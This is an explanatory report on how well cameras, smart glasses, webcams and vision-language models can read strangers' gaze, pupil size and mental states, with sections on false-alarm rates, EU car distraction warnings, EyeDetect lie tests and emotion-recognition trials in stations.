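Evidence on fears, sexual preferences and body weight comes largely from comparing groups, for example by how long they look at threatening pictures, naked bodies or food. Responses of individuals in different groups can overlap heavily, as they did for the drawings of naked people. Evidence about drugs also comes mostly from group comparisons, and a drug's effect on the pupil at one moment does not show that a person uses it habitually.

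Age, health and personality can have statistically significant links to eye movements but explain little of the variation in them. In *Visual exploration dynamics are low-dimensional and driven by intrinsic factors*, age, sex, education, cognitive tests and personality scores together explained only 12 percent of the variation in how people moved their eyes, though the link was statistically significant. Eye measures may still help a doctor diagnose an illness, since the doctor examines a patient who already has symptoms and can run other tests.

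### When the state is rare

Even a good classifier gives mostly false alarms when the state it looks for is rare. Suppose a camera system looks for acute distress among 1,000 passengers, 50 (5 percent) of whom are in that state. The system has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it flags 80 percent of the distressed passengers, and a specificity of 80 percent, meaning it leaves 80 percent of the others unflagged. These are generous figures for judging a stranger's mental state. The system would flag 40 distressed passengers and 190 others, so about 83 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

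The system flags 40 of the 50 distressed passengers and 190 of the other 950, or 20 percent. About 17 percent of the 230 passengers it flags are therefore distressed. It classifies about 80 percent of all passengers correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 95 percent correctly.

This problem is easy to miss in published tests because the states are common there. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (2026) lists four eye-gaze datasets, with between 43 and 111 people each, in which mind wandering makes up 31 to 47 percent of the labelled samples. If 400 of 1,000 people were in the state, the same system would correctly flag 320 of them and wrongly flag 120 of the other 600, so about 73 percent of its alarms would be right. If only 5 percent were in the state, a system with the same sensitivity would have to wrongly flag about 4 percent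 of the others, instead of 20 percent, for half of its alarms to be right.

The system is better at ruling out distress. Of the 770 passengers it does not flag, 760 (about 99 percent) are not distressed. But 95 percent of all passengers are not distressed, so not being flagged adds little information.

### Watching one person for longer

If errors were independent of one another and the person's state did not change, waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would raise the share of alarms that are correct. In the example, that share would rise from 17 percent after one alarm to 46 percent after two and 77 percent after three.

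However, errors about the same person are not independent. Suppose half of the false alarms come from people the system always flags as distressed, perhaps because their pupils are naturally large. That is 95 of the 950 passengers who are not distressed. Even if the system also flagged all 50 distressed passengers every time, repeating the test could not separate the two groups. At best, 50 of the 145 people flagged every time, or about 34 percent, would be distressed.

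Hoppe and colleagues found consistent errors when they compared the personality predictions from the first and second halves of each recording. For the second curiosity questionnaire, the predictions from the two halves correlated at 0.68, although they were less accurate than guessing. Watching a participant for longer would mostly have produced the same wrong answer.

Longer observation reduces random noise. In one of the networks that Oppelt and colleagues tested, the AUC rose from 0.74 with five seconds of data to 0.79 with 40 seconds and 0.82 with 90 seconds. Touati and Fekete averaged predictions over 30 seconds, but this raised accuracy only from 85.0 to 85.3 percent. Longer windows can also reduce accuracy if the mental state changes, which is the explanation *GazeMind* gives for its lower accuracy with ten or twenty seconds.

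The main benefit of repeated observation is a personal baseline, which removes the stable differences between people that make strangers hard to judge. But a baseline is useful only if the observer knows what state it represents. Oppelt and colleagues rescaled recordings to each person's own average, and those recordings included easy and hard periods by design. *GazeMind* calibrates to its wearer with a task whose difficulty the researchers control. A station camera that saw the same commuter every morning would have no such reference. If the commuter were anxious every morning, the system would record anxiety as normal and might flag the first relaxed day as unusual.

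## How well ordinary cameras can measure a stranger's eyes

Most of the evidence so far comes from trackers that light a volunteer's eyes with infrared lamps from less than a metre away. A camera in a phone, a car or a pair of glasses usually works in visible light, without calibration, and at whatever distance a stranger is standing. The first limit on how much of the eye it can record is the number of pixels the eye fills.

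### Counting the pixels

The first-generation Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, for example, take 12-megapixel photos of 3024 by 4032 pixels, according to Ray-Ban's *AI GLASSES*. Pochon and Cabana tested six models of smart glasses in a laboratory for *From faces to HDR scenes* and measured this model's field of view at 66 degrees horizontally and 83 degrees vertically.

The width of the scene that fits into the picture is

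width = 2 × distance × tan(66° / 2)

At 1.5 metres this comes to 1.95 metres. Across that width, 3024 pixels give about 1.6 pixels per millimetre. A pupil 4 millimetres wide therefore covers about 6 pixels, and when it widens by 0.1 millimetres, its image grows by about a sixth of a pixel.

Video has fewer pixels than photos. Digital Camera World lists the video mode as 1440 by 1920 pixels at 30 frames a second. The numbers below assume that video covers the same field of view as photos.

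| Distance | Mode | Pixels per mm | Pixels across a 4 mm pupil | Growth for a 0.1 mm dilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Photo | 4.7 | 19 | 0.47 pixels |
| 0.5 m | Video | 2.2 | 8.9 | 0.22 pixels |
| 1.5 m | Photo | 1.6 | 6.2 | 0.16 pixels |
| 1.5 m | Video | 0.74 | 3.0 | 0.07 pixels |
| 3 m | Photo | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.08 pixels |
| 3 m | Video | 0.37 | 1.5 | 0.04 pixels |

Even a dilation of 0.3 millimetres, which is large for mental effort, would widen the pupil by only half a pixel in a photo taken from 1.5 metres, and by about a fifth of a pixel in video.

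Software can sometimes measure changes in pupil size smaller than a pixel. A pixel on the edge of the pupil records a mixture of dark pupil and lighter iris, so it gets slightly darker as the pupil widens. But this works only if the picture is sharp, with little noise and a clear contrast between pupil and iris. Pochon and Cabana found that noise was much more obvious in the glasses' videos than in their photos, and could be noticeable even in bright light. Detail dropped quickly as the light dimmed, and the glasses often made backlit faces too dark.

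The lens also limits detail. Pochon and Cabana report that the lens openings of these glasses are rarely wider than 1 millimetre, and light spreads out when it passes through such a small hole. The standard formula for this blur, 1.22 × wavelength / diameter, implies that in green light, a 1 millimetre opening blurs together two points 1.5 metres away if they are less than about 1 millimetre apart. One photo pixel covers only 0.65 millimetres at that distance, so more megapixels behind the same lens would add little detail.

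Video could still improve. Meta's *Guide to shooting POV with AI glasses* lists a maximum resolution of "3K" for the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta and the Oakley Meta. If that means about 3,000 pixels on the longer side, and the field of view is similar, a pupil 1.5 metres away would be four or five pixels wide instead of three.

### Zoom, infrared light and averaging

A long lens could overcome much of this. In *Human brain local field potential recordings*, a laboratory camera about 60 centimetres from the face recorded roughly 0.1 millimetres per pixel, 150 times a second. To match that detail, the Ray-Ban camera would need about 6.5 times its current magnification from 1.5 metres and about 13 times from 3 metres, along with a wider opening to reduce the blur. Glasses frames have little room for such a lens, but a camera on a station wall could have one.

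A long lens also narrows the view. At 6.5 times the magnification, the picture would be only 30 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres, so a person or a program would have to keep the camera aimed at one face. Wearers of the Meta Ray-Ban Display can zoom with a gesture or a voice command, according to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*. Zooming adds detail only if the lens itself magnifies more, because enlarging part of the picture makes the same pixels bigger.

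Infrared light would help by making the iris look bright against the black pupil. In *A Custom-made Pupillometer System for Characterizing Pupillary Light Response* (2018), Kıylıoğlu, Kılıç and colleagues removed a webcam's infrared filter, fixed the webcam to a chin rest and added infrared lamps. They could then record how pupils responded to light. In *Open-source event-related pupillometry using PupilEXT* (2026), Bényei, Niehorster and colleagues compared an industrial camera with a commercial eye tracker, using the tracker's own lamps to light the eyes, and found no systematic difference in the timing or size of the light responses.

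These results suggest that a laboratory tracker is specialised largely in its lighting and position, which a passing camera lacks. Light from a small lamp also weakens with the square of the distance, so a face 3 metres away receives 1/36 of the light it would at 0.5 metres.

Averaging over video frames reduces random errors. Suppose software measures the width of a pupil 1.5 metres away with a random error of half a pixel, or 0.68 millimetres, in each frame. Averaging the 30 frames from one second would reduce the error to 0.12 millimetres. To detect a dilation, the software has to compare the averages from two different seconds, which raises the error to about 0.17 millimetres. It could then distinguish a dilation of 0.5 millimetres from random error, but not one of 0.1 millimetres.

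This calculation is optimistic because it treats the frames as independent. A shadow, a turned head or a blurred lens affects all 30 frames in the same way, and averaging does not remove errors that repeat. Averaging over a much longer period doesn't solve the problem either, because the pupil changes size within seconds for other reasons.

### Pupil size from webcams and phones

Researchers have nevertheless estimated pupil size from ordinary webcam images. For *EyeDentify*, they recorded 51 people aged 21 to 44 with a computer's built-in webcam while an infrared eye tracker measured their pupils. Each person started 50 three-second recordings, and the screen changed between white, black, grey and four other colours to make their pupils change size. After removing blinks, the researchers had 212,073 images. They cropped each eye to 32 by 16 pixels, so the pupil can have covered only a few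 pixels.

They trained neural networks to estimate the pupil's diameter from these crops and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The best network had an average error of 0.134 millimetres for the left eye and 0.140 for the right. This is surprisingly good for such small pictures, but the error is about as large as a modest dilation caused by effort. One participant's pupils measured 2.16 to 2.28 millimetres in front of a white screen and 2.45 to 2.80 in front of a black one, so the average error was about a third of the change between the two screens.

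The networks may also have got part of their accuracy from the light on the face. Maps of the areas that most influenced the estimates showed that the best network relied mainly on the skin around the eye and hardly at all on the iris. In this experiment the colour of the screen changed both the size of the pupil and the colour of the skin, so a network could estimate pupil size partly by recognising the screen colour, much as some classifiers of mental states recognise the task. This cue would be useless when effort widens the pupil under constant light, because the skin doesn't change colour.

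*PupilSense* (Shah, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) reports a second test on the same data. Networks were trained on all but one of the 51 people and tested on the remaining person, and this was repeated for everyone. The better network was off by an average of 3.2 percent for the left eye and 3.6 percent for the right. That error is about as large as the difference in average dilation between the easiest and hardest sums in the multiplication experiment by de Winter and colleagues, which was 3.4 percentage points. Some of the webcam error may be a constant offset for each person, which would cancel out when software follows changes in one eye. But the network would still have to follow changes that light did not cause, and its training data were designed to produce changes through light.

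Enlarging the images with software made little difference. In *Webcam-based Pupil Diameter Prediction Benefits from Upscaling*, Shah, Moser and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on the *EyeDentify* recordings, including AI programs that fill in missing detail. The lowest average error fell from 0.126 to 0.123 millimetres for the left eye and from 0.145 to 0.132 for the right. Some of the AI programs added glare or changed the size of the eye and the colour of the iris, so an enlarged image can look sharper without making the measurement more accurate.

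Phones have had mixed results even with the pupil's large response to light. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Using smartphone pupillometer application to measure pupil size and light reflex*, held a phone close to the eyes of 50 volunteers and used its flash to make the pupils shrink. The app measured a typical constriction of 27 percent in the right eye, compared with 35 percent for a clinical instrument. About 30 percent of the volunteers needed two attempts to get usable pictures, and about 6 percent needed more than three.

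A newer phone program, *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026), clearly captured the pupil shrinking and widening in 17 of 20 recordings made with a desk lamp. In the other three, poor contrast or head position made the estimate unstable. When the same person repeated the test, the measured speed of constriction typically varied by 18 percent.

All these tests measured a cooperative person who sat at a screen or held still for a nearby phone, not a passer-by several metres away, so a smart-glasses camera can be expected to measure a stranger's eyes less accurately. Even the cameras in these tests were far less accurate than laboratory equipment. *Pupil dilation tracks the dynamics of mnemonic interference resolution* used an infrared tracker 70 centimetres from the face that could detect changes in pupil size of 0.004 millimetres, according to its manufacturer.

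### Viewing angle and dark irises

A stranger rarely looks straight into the camera, and a pupil seen from an angle looks narrower. A flat disc turned 30 degrees away looks 13 percent narrower, which would make a 4 millimetre pupil look about half a millimetre smaller. The real effect is somewhat weaker because the cornea bends light leaving the eye, but it is still larger than most dilations caused by effort, so a sideways glance can completely hide such a dilation.

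Researchers can reduce the effect of viewing angle by measuring the long axis of the pupil's oval image, which changes less. They can also fit a three-dimensional model of the eye to many close-up images. Even with a camera next to the eye, such a model removes the effect only on average across people and leaves errors for each individual. In a picture where the pupil is 6 pixels wide, software can hardly fit an oval precisely enough for these corrections.

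Distance causes a similar error. When someone moves from 1.5 to 1.4 metres from the camera, the image of their pupil grows by 7 percent, about as much as the pupil itself might grow when they look at an arousing picture. Several phone programs, including *SKINOPATHY AI*, avoid this by dividing the width of the pupil by the width of the iris, which stays nearly constant. The software has to find the edge between pupil and iris to do this.

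The edge between the pupil and the iris is hard to see in a dark brown eye because melanin in the iris absorbs visible light, making the iris look almost as black as the pupil. *At-Home Pupillometry using Smartphone Facial Identification Cameras* describes an earlier phone study in which 23 percent of the scans failed to find the pupil or the iris, and most of those scans were of darker eyes. Barry and Wang (2023), in *Racially fair pupillometry measurements for RGB smartphone cameras*, note that most earlier phone studies either excluded people with dark irises or reported poor results for them.

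Melanin reflects more near-infrared light than visible light, but phone cameras have filters that block near-infrared. Barry and Wang's attachment instead lights the eye with deep red light at the edge of the visible range, which the filters let through. Across four phone models and 11 people, it increased the contrast between pupil and iris by an average of 451 percent. In a test against a clinical instrument with 12 people, the average error was about 2.4 percent. The attachment has a magnifying lens and a rubber cup that fits around the eye, so a bystander would notice it.

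A system that measured strangers' pupils in visible light would therefore probably fail more often, or make larger errors, for people with dark eyes. Its published accuracy might not show this. *EyeDentify*, for example, did not record eye colour and mostly left out people who wore glasses.

### The direction of the gaze

From a distance, gaze is easier to measure than pupil size because the visible change is larger. When the eye turns 10 degrees, the iris moves about 2 millimetres, roughly 20 times the size of a 0.1-millimetre pupil dilation. The head usually turns too, and it fills many more pixels than an eye.

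Gaze estimation computes the direction of someone's gaze from an image of the face or eyes, now mostly with neural networks. In 2022, Ahmed Abdelrahman and colleagues reported typical results for their network, L2CS-Net. Its average error was 3.9 degrees on webcam recordings of 15 people using their own laptops in everyday life, and 10.4 degrees on recordings of 238 people indoors and outdoors, at various distances and angles.

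The laptop result is close to the 4-degree error that Nyström and colleagues describe for an infrared tracker without calibration, and about eight times the error of a calibrated one. The second result is a better guide to a stranger on a platform. An error of 10 degrees misplaces the point of gaze by 35 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres from the person, and by nearly 90 centimetres at 5 metres. Software with that error is usually accurate enough to show whether a passenger is facing the departures board or the track, but not which line of the board the passenger is reading.

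Individual errors can also be much larger than these averages. When the average error is 10 degrees, some estimates will be off by 20 degrees or more, and a brief view of a stranger gives little indication of which ones.

### Eye contact and looks towards cars

A camera worn on the face can be used for the simpler task of detecting whether someone is looking at the wearer. This is simpler because the answer is yes or no, and the camera sits close to where that person would be looking.

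In 2020, Eunji Chong and colleagues tested how well a neural network could detect eye contact in video from a small camera on an adult's glasses, recorded during face-to-face sessions. Human coders marked the moments when the other person made eye contact. The researchers trained the network on about 4.3 million images of 103 people, 57 of whom had a diagnosis of autism, and tested it on 18 people. When the network detected eye contact, it was right 93.6 percent of the time, and it found 94.3 percent of all moments of eye contact. Ten trained human coders averaged 91.8 and 94.6 percent on the same measures.

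This is one of the strongest results for any camera wearable in daily life, and it required no calibration. But the people in the sessions sat close to the camera in good light and were there to interact with the wearer. In a street, few passers-by look at the wearer, so a larger share of the detections would be false, just as most alarms for rare distress are false.

The camera's position matters too. In Meta's *Camera glasses*, the camera sits in a corner of the frame. Digital Camera World lists the frame as 146 millimetres wide, so the camera is about 7 centimetres from the bridge of the nose. A person 1 metre away who looks at the bridge of the wearer's nose is therefore looking about 4 degrees to one side of the camera. A network trained with a central camera would need new training data to allow for this offset.

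Eye contact, like any other look, does not reveal its reason, which for a stranger may be recognition, irritation or curiosity about the glasses.

Developers of self-driving cars want to know whether a pedestrian has looked at the car, since one who has may be less likely to step in front of it. In *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021), Younes Belkada and colleagues describe a network that estimates the positions of points on the body and head, such as the nose, ears and shoulders. It infers from these whether the pedestrian is looking towards the car, without examining the eyes closely. It transferred better to new scenes than a network that used the raw images.

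If a car had the same camera as the Ray-Ban glasses, the iris of a pedestrian 10 metres away would be less than 3 pixels wide in a photo. At the distances that matter to a driver, such a system therefore mostly detects that a head is turned towards the car, and the pedestrian may still not have noticed it.

### Vision-language models

Smart glasses increasingly come with an assistant that answers questions about what the camera records, using a general AI model called a vision-language model. Wearers can ask it what a stranger is looking at without anyone building a special gaze detector, so the model's accuracy matters for bystanders.

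For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photos of an actor sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects, then asked vision-language models to choose the object from a list. The researchers varied the distance between the objects and the camera angle, and gave each model each photo 16 times with differently worded questions.

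When the actor could turn his head naturally, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the right one of two objects 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On similar photos from a separate set of 900, 59 participants were right 94 percent of the time. With four objects, GPT-5.2 was right 31 percent of the time and people 76 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The researchers then tested eye direction separately from head direction, using some photos in which the actor kept his head still and moved only his eyes from one object to another. With three or four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 chose the object his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. All the models tested were more accurate when the head and eyes pointed at the same object, and they tended to give the same answer as before when only the eyes had moved.

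Zhang and colleagues think this happens mainly because of the training data, in which heads and eyes usually point the same way and close views of eyes are rare. To test the idea, they gave Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model with the same bias, extra training on their own photos. Its accuracy on photos where head and eyes pointed different ways rose from 16 to 34 percent. Low resolution does not explain the errors, since people saw the pictures at the same size as the models and larger versions did not make GPT-5.2 more accurate.

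A model that relies on head direction will often be right, because people usually turn their heads towards what they look at. It will misjudge sidelong glances, such as a passenger's quick look at a neighbour's phone. The photos showed only one actor, so the percentages could differ for other faces.

The controlled photos also cast doubt on the good scores of specialised models. Gaze-LLE had matched human accuracy on GazeFollow, a standard collection of photos from the internet, but it was right only 78 percent of the time on the controlled photos with two objects. On GazeFollow, the correct answer is where other viewers thought the person was looking. A model can match those viewers by using the head and the scene as they did, even when the person was looking elsewhere.

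In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on GazeFollow in May 2026. The models had to find the point in the picture that a person was looking at, a task called gaze following. The researchers measured the angle between the true and estimated gaze directions across the flat picture, so errors in depth did not count. In a second task, the models judged whether two people in a video frame were looking at each other. Half of the pairs were, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.67.

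| Model | Average error in gaze direction | F1 score for mutual gaze |
|---|---|---|
| MTGS, a specialised gaze model | 11.0° | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training on gaze | 14.2° | 0.93 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 16.4° | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking | 22.4° | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training | 29.9° | 0.80 |

A single human viewer also had an error of 11.0 degrees measured against the other viewers, so the specialised model had reached the limit of what this collection can measure. The general models were worse at finding the exact spot where a person was looking, but came close to the specialised model in judging mutual gaze. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging mutual gaze depends more on understanding the social situation than on geometry. Two people who face each other in conversation are probably looking at each other, and a model can guess this without seeing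 their eyes clearly.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores are not the limit of what such systems can do. The specialised and retrained models also show that general models have room to improve. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a small open model on several hundred thousand questions about gaze reduced its error in naming the direction of someone's gaze by 84 percent. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues reduced the small Qwen model's average error from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees with instructions alone, by asking it to reason step by step and giving it two worked examples.

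Better training cannot make up for detail the camera never recorded, though. If the iris of a stranger across the street is only 2 or 3 pixels wide, even an excellent model has to rely on the head and the surroundings.

### What a passing camera can capture

Whether a camera can measure a signal depends largely on how big the signal is in the picture. The table below assumes typical adult sizes and the same 12-megapixel photo as before.

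| Signal | Actual size | At 1.5 m | At 3 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the head | 150 mm | 233 pixels | 116 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Width of the iris | 12 mm | 19 pixels | 9 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
| Movement of the iris when the eye turns 10 degrees | 2 mm | 3.1 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Large dilation caused by effort | 0.3 mm | 0.47 pixels | 0.23 pixels | 0.07 pixels |

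Head direction is the most reliable signal, and a camera can capture it from across a street. But it is only a rough sign of attention, because the eyes can point somewhere else.

An ordinary camera can estimate a stranger's rough gaze direction from within a few metres if the face is well lit and turned towards the camera. The estimate can show which side of a room someone is looking at, but rarely which of two neighbouring faces. Eye contact with the person wearing the camera is the most precise signal from the eyes themselves, and software can detect it about as well as trained people can at conversational distance. Farther away, the software has to rely increasingly on the direction of the head.

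Current smart glasses cannot measure small changes in pupil size at ordinary distances. They might detect a large change, such as the pupil's response to sudden darkness, in a light-coloured eye half a metre away, but the wearer would learn little from it. A fixed camera with a long lens and infrared lamps, aimed at people who have to stop at a gate, could record much smaller changes, but it would still lack a baseline for each person and a record of the light they had just walked through.

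## Systems in use: cars, lie tests, stations and smart glasses

Companies and public bodies already use cameras to judge whether people are attentive, honest or happy. Some uses need little more than a rough gaze direction, while others depend on a link between a bodily sign and a particular thought. The systems also differ in whether the people they watch had any say.

| System | What it records | What its makers or operators say it can infer | Did the person agree? |
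|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction warnings in EU cars | Direction of the driver's gaze, and for how long | The driver is not watching the road | The driver can switch it off, but only for one trip |
| EyeDetect | Pupil size, blinks and reading behaviour | The person is lying | Yes, though sometimes to get or keep a job |
| ViaQuatro's advertising doors | Faces of passengers | Emotion, gender and age group | No |
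| Network Rail's trial | Faces of passengers | Emotion, gender and age range | No |
| Meta's Aria research glasses | The wearer's eyes and the scene ahead | Where the wearer is looking | The wearer did, but people in the scene may not have |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | The scene ahead | Answers to the wearer's questions | The wearer did, bystanders did not |

### Distraction warnings in cars

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars, trucks and buses sold in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, as Norman reports in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (2026). The requirement had applied to new vehicle types since July 2024, according to a UK government summary of the rule. The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted a regulation based on the EU rule in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction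 Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The system must warn a driver whose gaze stays in a low zone for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. This zone lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and typically includes the lap, gear lever and footwell. It excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. In difficult conditions, which the manufacturer must declare, either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer.

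In 3.5 seconds, a car travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. Just below 50 km/h, the longer limit applies, so a driver could cover about 80 metres before the warning.

Ordinary gaze estimation can support this modest inference because the low zone is so large that an error of several degrees matters only near its edge. The system also doesn't need to determine why the driver is looking down. Someone who stares at their lap for 3.5 seconds can't see the road in detail, whether they are reading a message or looking for a dropped coin.

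Even so, the system can misjudge the zone for some drivers, because the rule defines the angles from a fixed point in the vehicle's design rather than from the driver's eyes. If a tall driver's eyes are 5 centimetres above that point, the angle to a spot on the dashboard 80 centimetres away changes by about 3 degrees.

The rule also leaves out a good deal of distraction. A driver who looks at a billboard through the side window, or at a phone held up in front of the windscreen, is looking at a permitted zone. A driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about an argument at work gives the system nothing to detect. Manufacturers may add warnings for this "cognitive distraction", but the rule does not require them.

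The EU rule may also miss repeated short looks away from the road. A study on the European Commission's website found that drivers commonly glance back and forth between the road and whatever is distracting them. It cites a threshold from earlier research of more than two seconds of looking away in any six, whereas the EU rule times a single continuous look. Software must ignore brief interruptions, so that a flicker in the image doesn't restart the clock. The manufacturer decides how long an interruption to ignore, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds. A driver who looks down for three seconds, up for half a second and down for three more might therefore never get a warning.

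Before approving a vehicle type, the authorities must check the system with at least one test driver, who looks at points such as each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, though the manufacturer may choose to allow these. A system can therefore pass without anyone showing that it works for a driver with a beard and thick glasses.

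The rule's data limits are stricter than those on the other systems described here. The warning system must work without identifying anyone in the vehicle, may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must operate as a closed loop. These limits apply only to the warning system, so they don't cover other uses a car maker might have for a camera. In the United States, Subaru's DriverFocus uses its infrared camera to watch for distraction and to recognise registered drivers, so the car can adjust their seat and mirrors.

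### How often the warnings are wrong

Most of the field evidence is drivers' opinions. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In the previous 30 days, 97 percent of those who used the system had received at least one distraction alert, and 37 percent had received a drowsiness alert.

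Drivers thought that many of these alerts were mistaken. Twelve percent said they had never been distracted when a distraction alert sounded, and 37 percent said they had been distracted only some of the time. The most common situations in which drivers thought an alert was mistaken were changing lanes (52 percent), adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls (37 percent) and looking at the instruments (24 percent).

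Some of these alerts were probably correct. A driver choosing a radio station is looking away from the road, which the system is supposed to detect. The system stays silent while the turn signal is on, so some complaints about lane changes may come from drivers who didn't signal. Other alerts look like errors. Among 595 drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away or distracted, 31 percent had been shifting in their seat and 13 percent had been touching their face or head.

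Drowsiness alerts did worse. Of the drivers who received them, 81 percent said they had been alerted when they were not drowsy, and 12 percent said they had been about to fall asleep. Cox and colleagues cite a large study of everyday driving in which observers saw signs of drowsiness in under 2 percent of ordinary driving segments and distraction in nearly 52 percent. Because drowsiness is so rare, even a good detector gives many false alarms, as in the example of distressed passengers. The 81 percent is not a measured error rate, though, because drowsy drivers may not notice how tired they are.

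Nearly two-thirds of the drivers who used the system agreed that it made them safer, and 19 percent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. The survey did not check these beliefs against crash records. Only 1.7 percent of the 200,000 owners Subaru invited completed it, and most of those who did were men over 60. People with strong feelings about the alerts, good or bad, were probably more likely to answer. The institute designed the questions with Subaru.

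In Britain, What Car? tested the driver monitoring systems in six new cars for *Driver monitoring systems 2025*. Testers drove each car twice around a 10-mile loop of rural roads, according to *Your attention please*, an account of the same test. On the first lap they kept their eyes on the road as much as possible, so any distraction warning was likely to be false. The magazine concluded that some systems stayed silent until something dangerous happened, while others were so annoying that drivers were switching them off.

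Drivers can turn the warning off, but EU rules require it to come back on at the next start. The person being watched therefore gets the warning and can turn it off, unlike someone filmed in a station. Someone who borrows or rents the car can also turn it off, but may not know there is a camera. Passengers have no switch of their own, although the ban on identification covers them too.

### EyeDetect

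EyeDetect is a lie test that the Utah company Converus has sold since 2014. The person being tested answers true-or-false statements on a screen for about half an hour while an infrared eye tracker records their eyes. Software then scores the person's credibility from changes in pupil size, blinks, fixations, reading time and mistakes.

The idea comes from psychologists at the University of Utah, including John Kircher, who became Converus's chief scientist. They argued that lying takes effort, which widens the pupil, and that liars try to get past incriminating statements quickly. Anne Cook, Douglas Hacker and colleagues tested this in *Lyin' Eyes* (2012). They assigned members of the university community to commit one of two mock crimes or only to learn about them, then gave everyone a computer questionnaire about both.

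Guilty participants' pupils widened more at the statements they answered deceptively, and they spent less time reading and rereading those statements than the ones they answered truthfully. A formula that combined the measures correctly classified 85 percent of participants as guilty or innocent. Converus has advertised accuracy figures of 86 percent and above.

The design solves some of the usual problems with measuring pupils. The brightness of the screen barely changes, the software records which statement the person is reading, and it compares each person's reactions with their own reactions to other statements. An innocent person should react about equally to statements about the two crimes, so a stronger reaction to one of them counts as a sign of lying. But it can have other causes. Someone whose brother is in prison for selling drugs may react strongly to statements about drug dealing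 while answering them truthfully.

Independent evidence gives less reason for confidence. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, pooled the available experiments on signs of lying and found that liars' pupils were wider than truth-tellers' by 0.39 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen liar would have wider pupils than a randomly chosen truth-teller only about 61 percent of the time. EyeDetect should do better because it compares a person's answers with each other and uses several measures. But the figures for how much better come mostly from Kircher and others connected with the test, and few independent researchers have published evaluations.

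The mock crimes are also a limited guide to real use. Researchers know for certain who lied, but participants have little to lose. In a real job interview, a frightened innocent applicant may show the reactions that the formula links to guilt. The company usually never learns who lied, so it can't count its errors.

If a test were 85 percent accurate for both liars and truth-tellers, a failed result would have a Bayes factor of 85 / 15, or about 5.7, which is moderate evidence of lying. If 5 percent of applicants were lying, only about 23 percent of those who failed would be liars. The US National Research Council raised the same objection to the polygraph, an older lie test based on breathing, sweating and blood pressure, in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It judged that polygraph tests about a specific incident could do well above chance, but that polygraphs were too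 inaccurate for screening employees.

People know when they are taking an EyeDetect test and have to cooperate with the tracker, but it is less clear whether they take it freely. The journalist Mark Harris reported in Wired in 2018 that FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico had used it to screen drivers, and an applicant who refuses such a test may well not be hired. The test's accuracy is disputed even with a willing participant, a chosen list of statements and a half-hour recording, none of which is available with a passer-by.

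### Cameras in stations

In April 2018, ViaQuatro, the private operator of a metro line in São Paulo, announced the interactive platform doors it had installed at three stations. The doors had screens that showed advertisements and travel information, and cameras that filmed the people in front of them. Software estimated each person's gender, age group and emotion (happy, dissatisfied, surprised or neutral). Advertisers could then see how the public seemed to react.

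Passengers had not agreed to this and could hardly avoid it, since they had to board through the doors. ViaQuatro argued that the system only produced anonymous statistics and did not store images. The consumer group Idec sued in August 2018, and within weeks a court ordered the company to switch the cameras off. In 2021 a judge ordered ViaQuatro to pay damages, and in 2023 an appeal court raised them to 500,000 reais.

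Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, did not announce its use of emotion software to passengers in the same way. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request, and Matt Burgess described them in Wired in June 2024. Over about two years, Network Rail had tested AI cameras at eight stations, including London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly. Much of the trial concerned safety, such as detecting people on the tracks, overcrowding and slippery floors.

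In one part of the trial, cameras near the ticket barriers photographed people as they crossed a virtual line, and the system sent the pictures to Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, which estimated age range, gender and emotion. The documents suggested using the results to measure passenger satisfaction and to increase income from advertising and shops. Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trial, told Wired that the emotion analysis had stopped during the trial and that nobody had stored images while it was active.

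Neither operator is known to have published a test comparing the software's labels with what passengers felt. Amazon cautions in its documentation that Rekognition classifies only how a face looks, not a person's inner emotional state. Good evidence supports this caution. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl in only about 30 percent of cases when they are angry. People also scowl when concentrating or when the sun is in their eyes. Software that labelled every scowl as anger would therefore miss most angry passengers and mislabel many calm ones.

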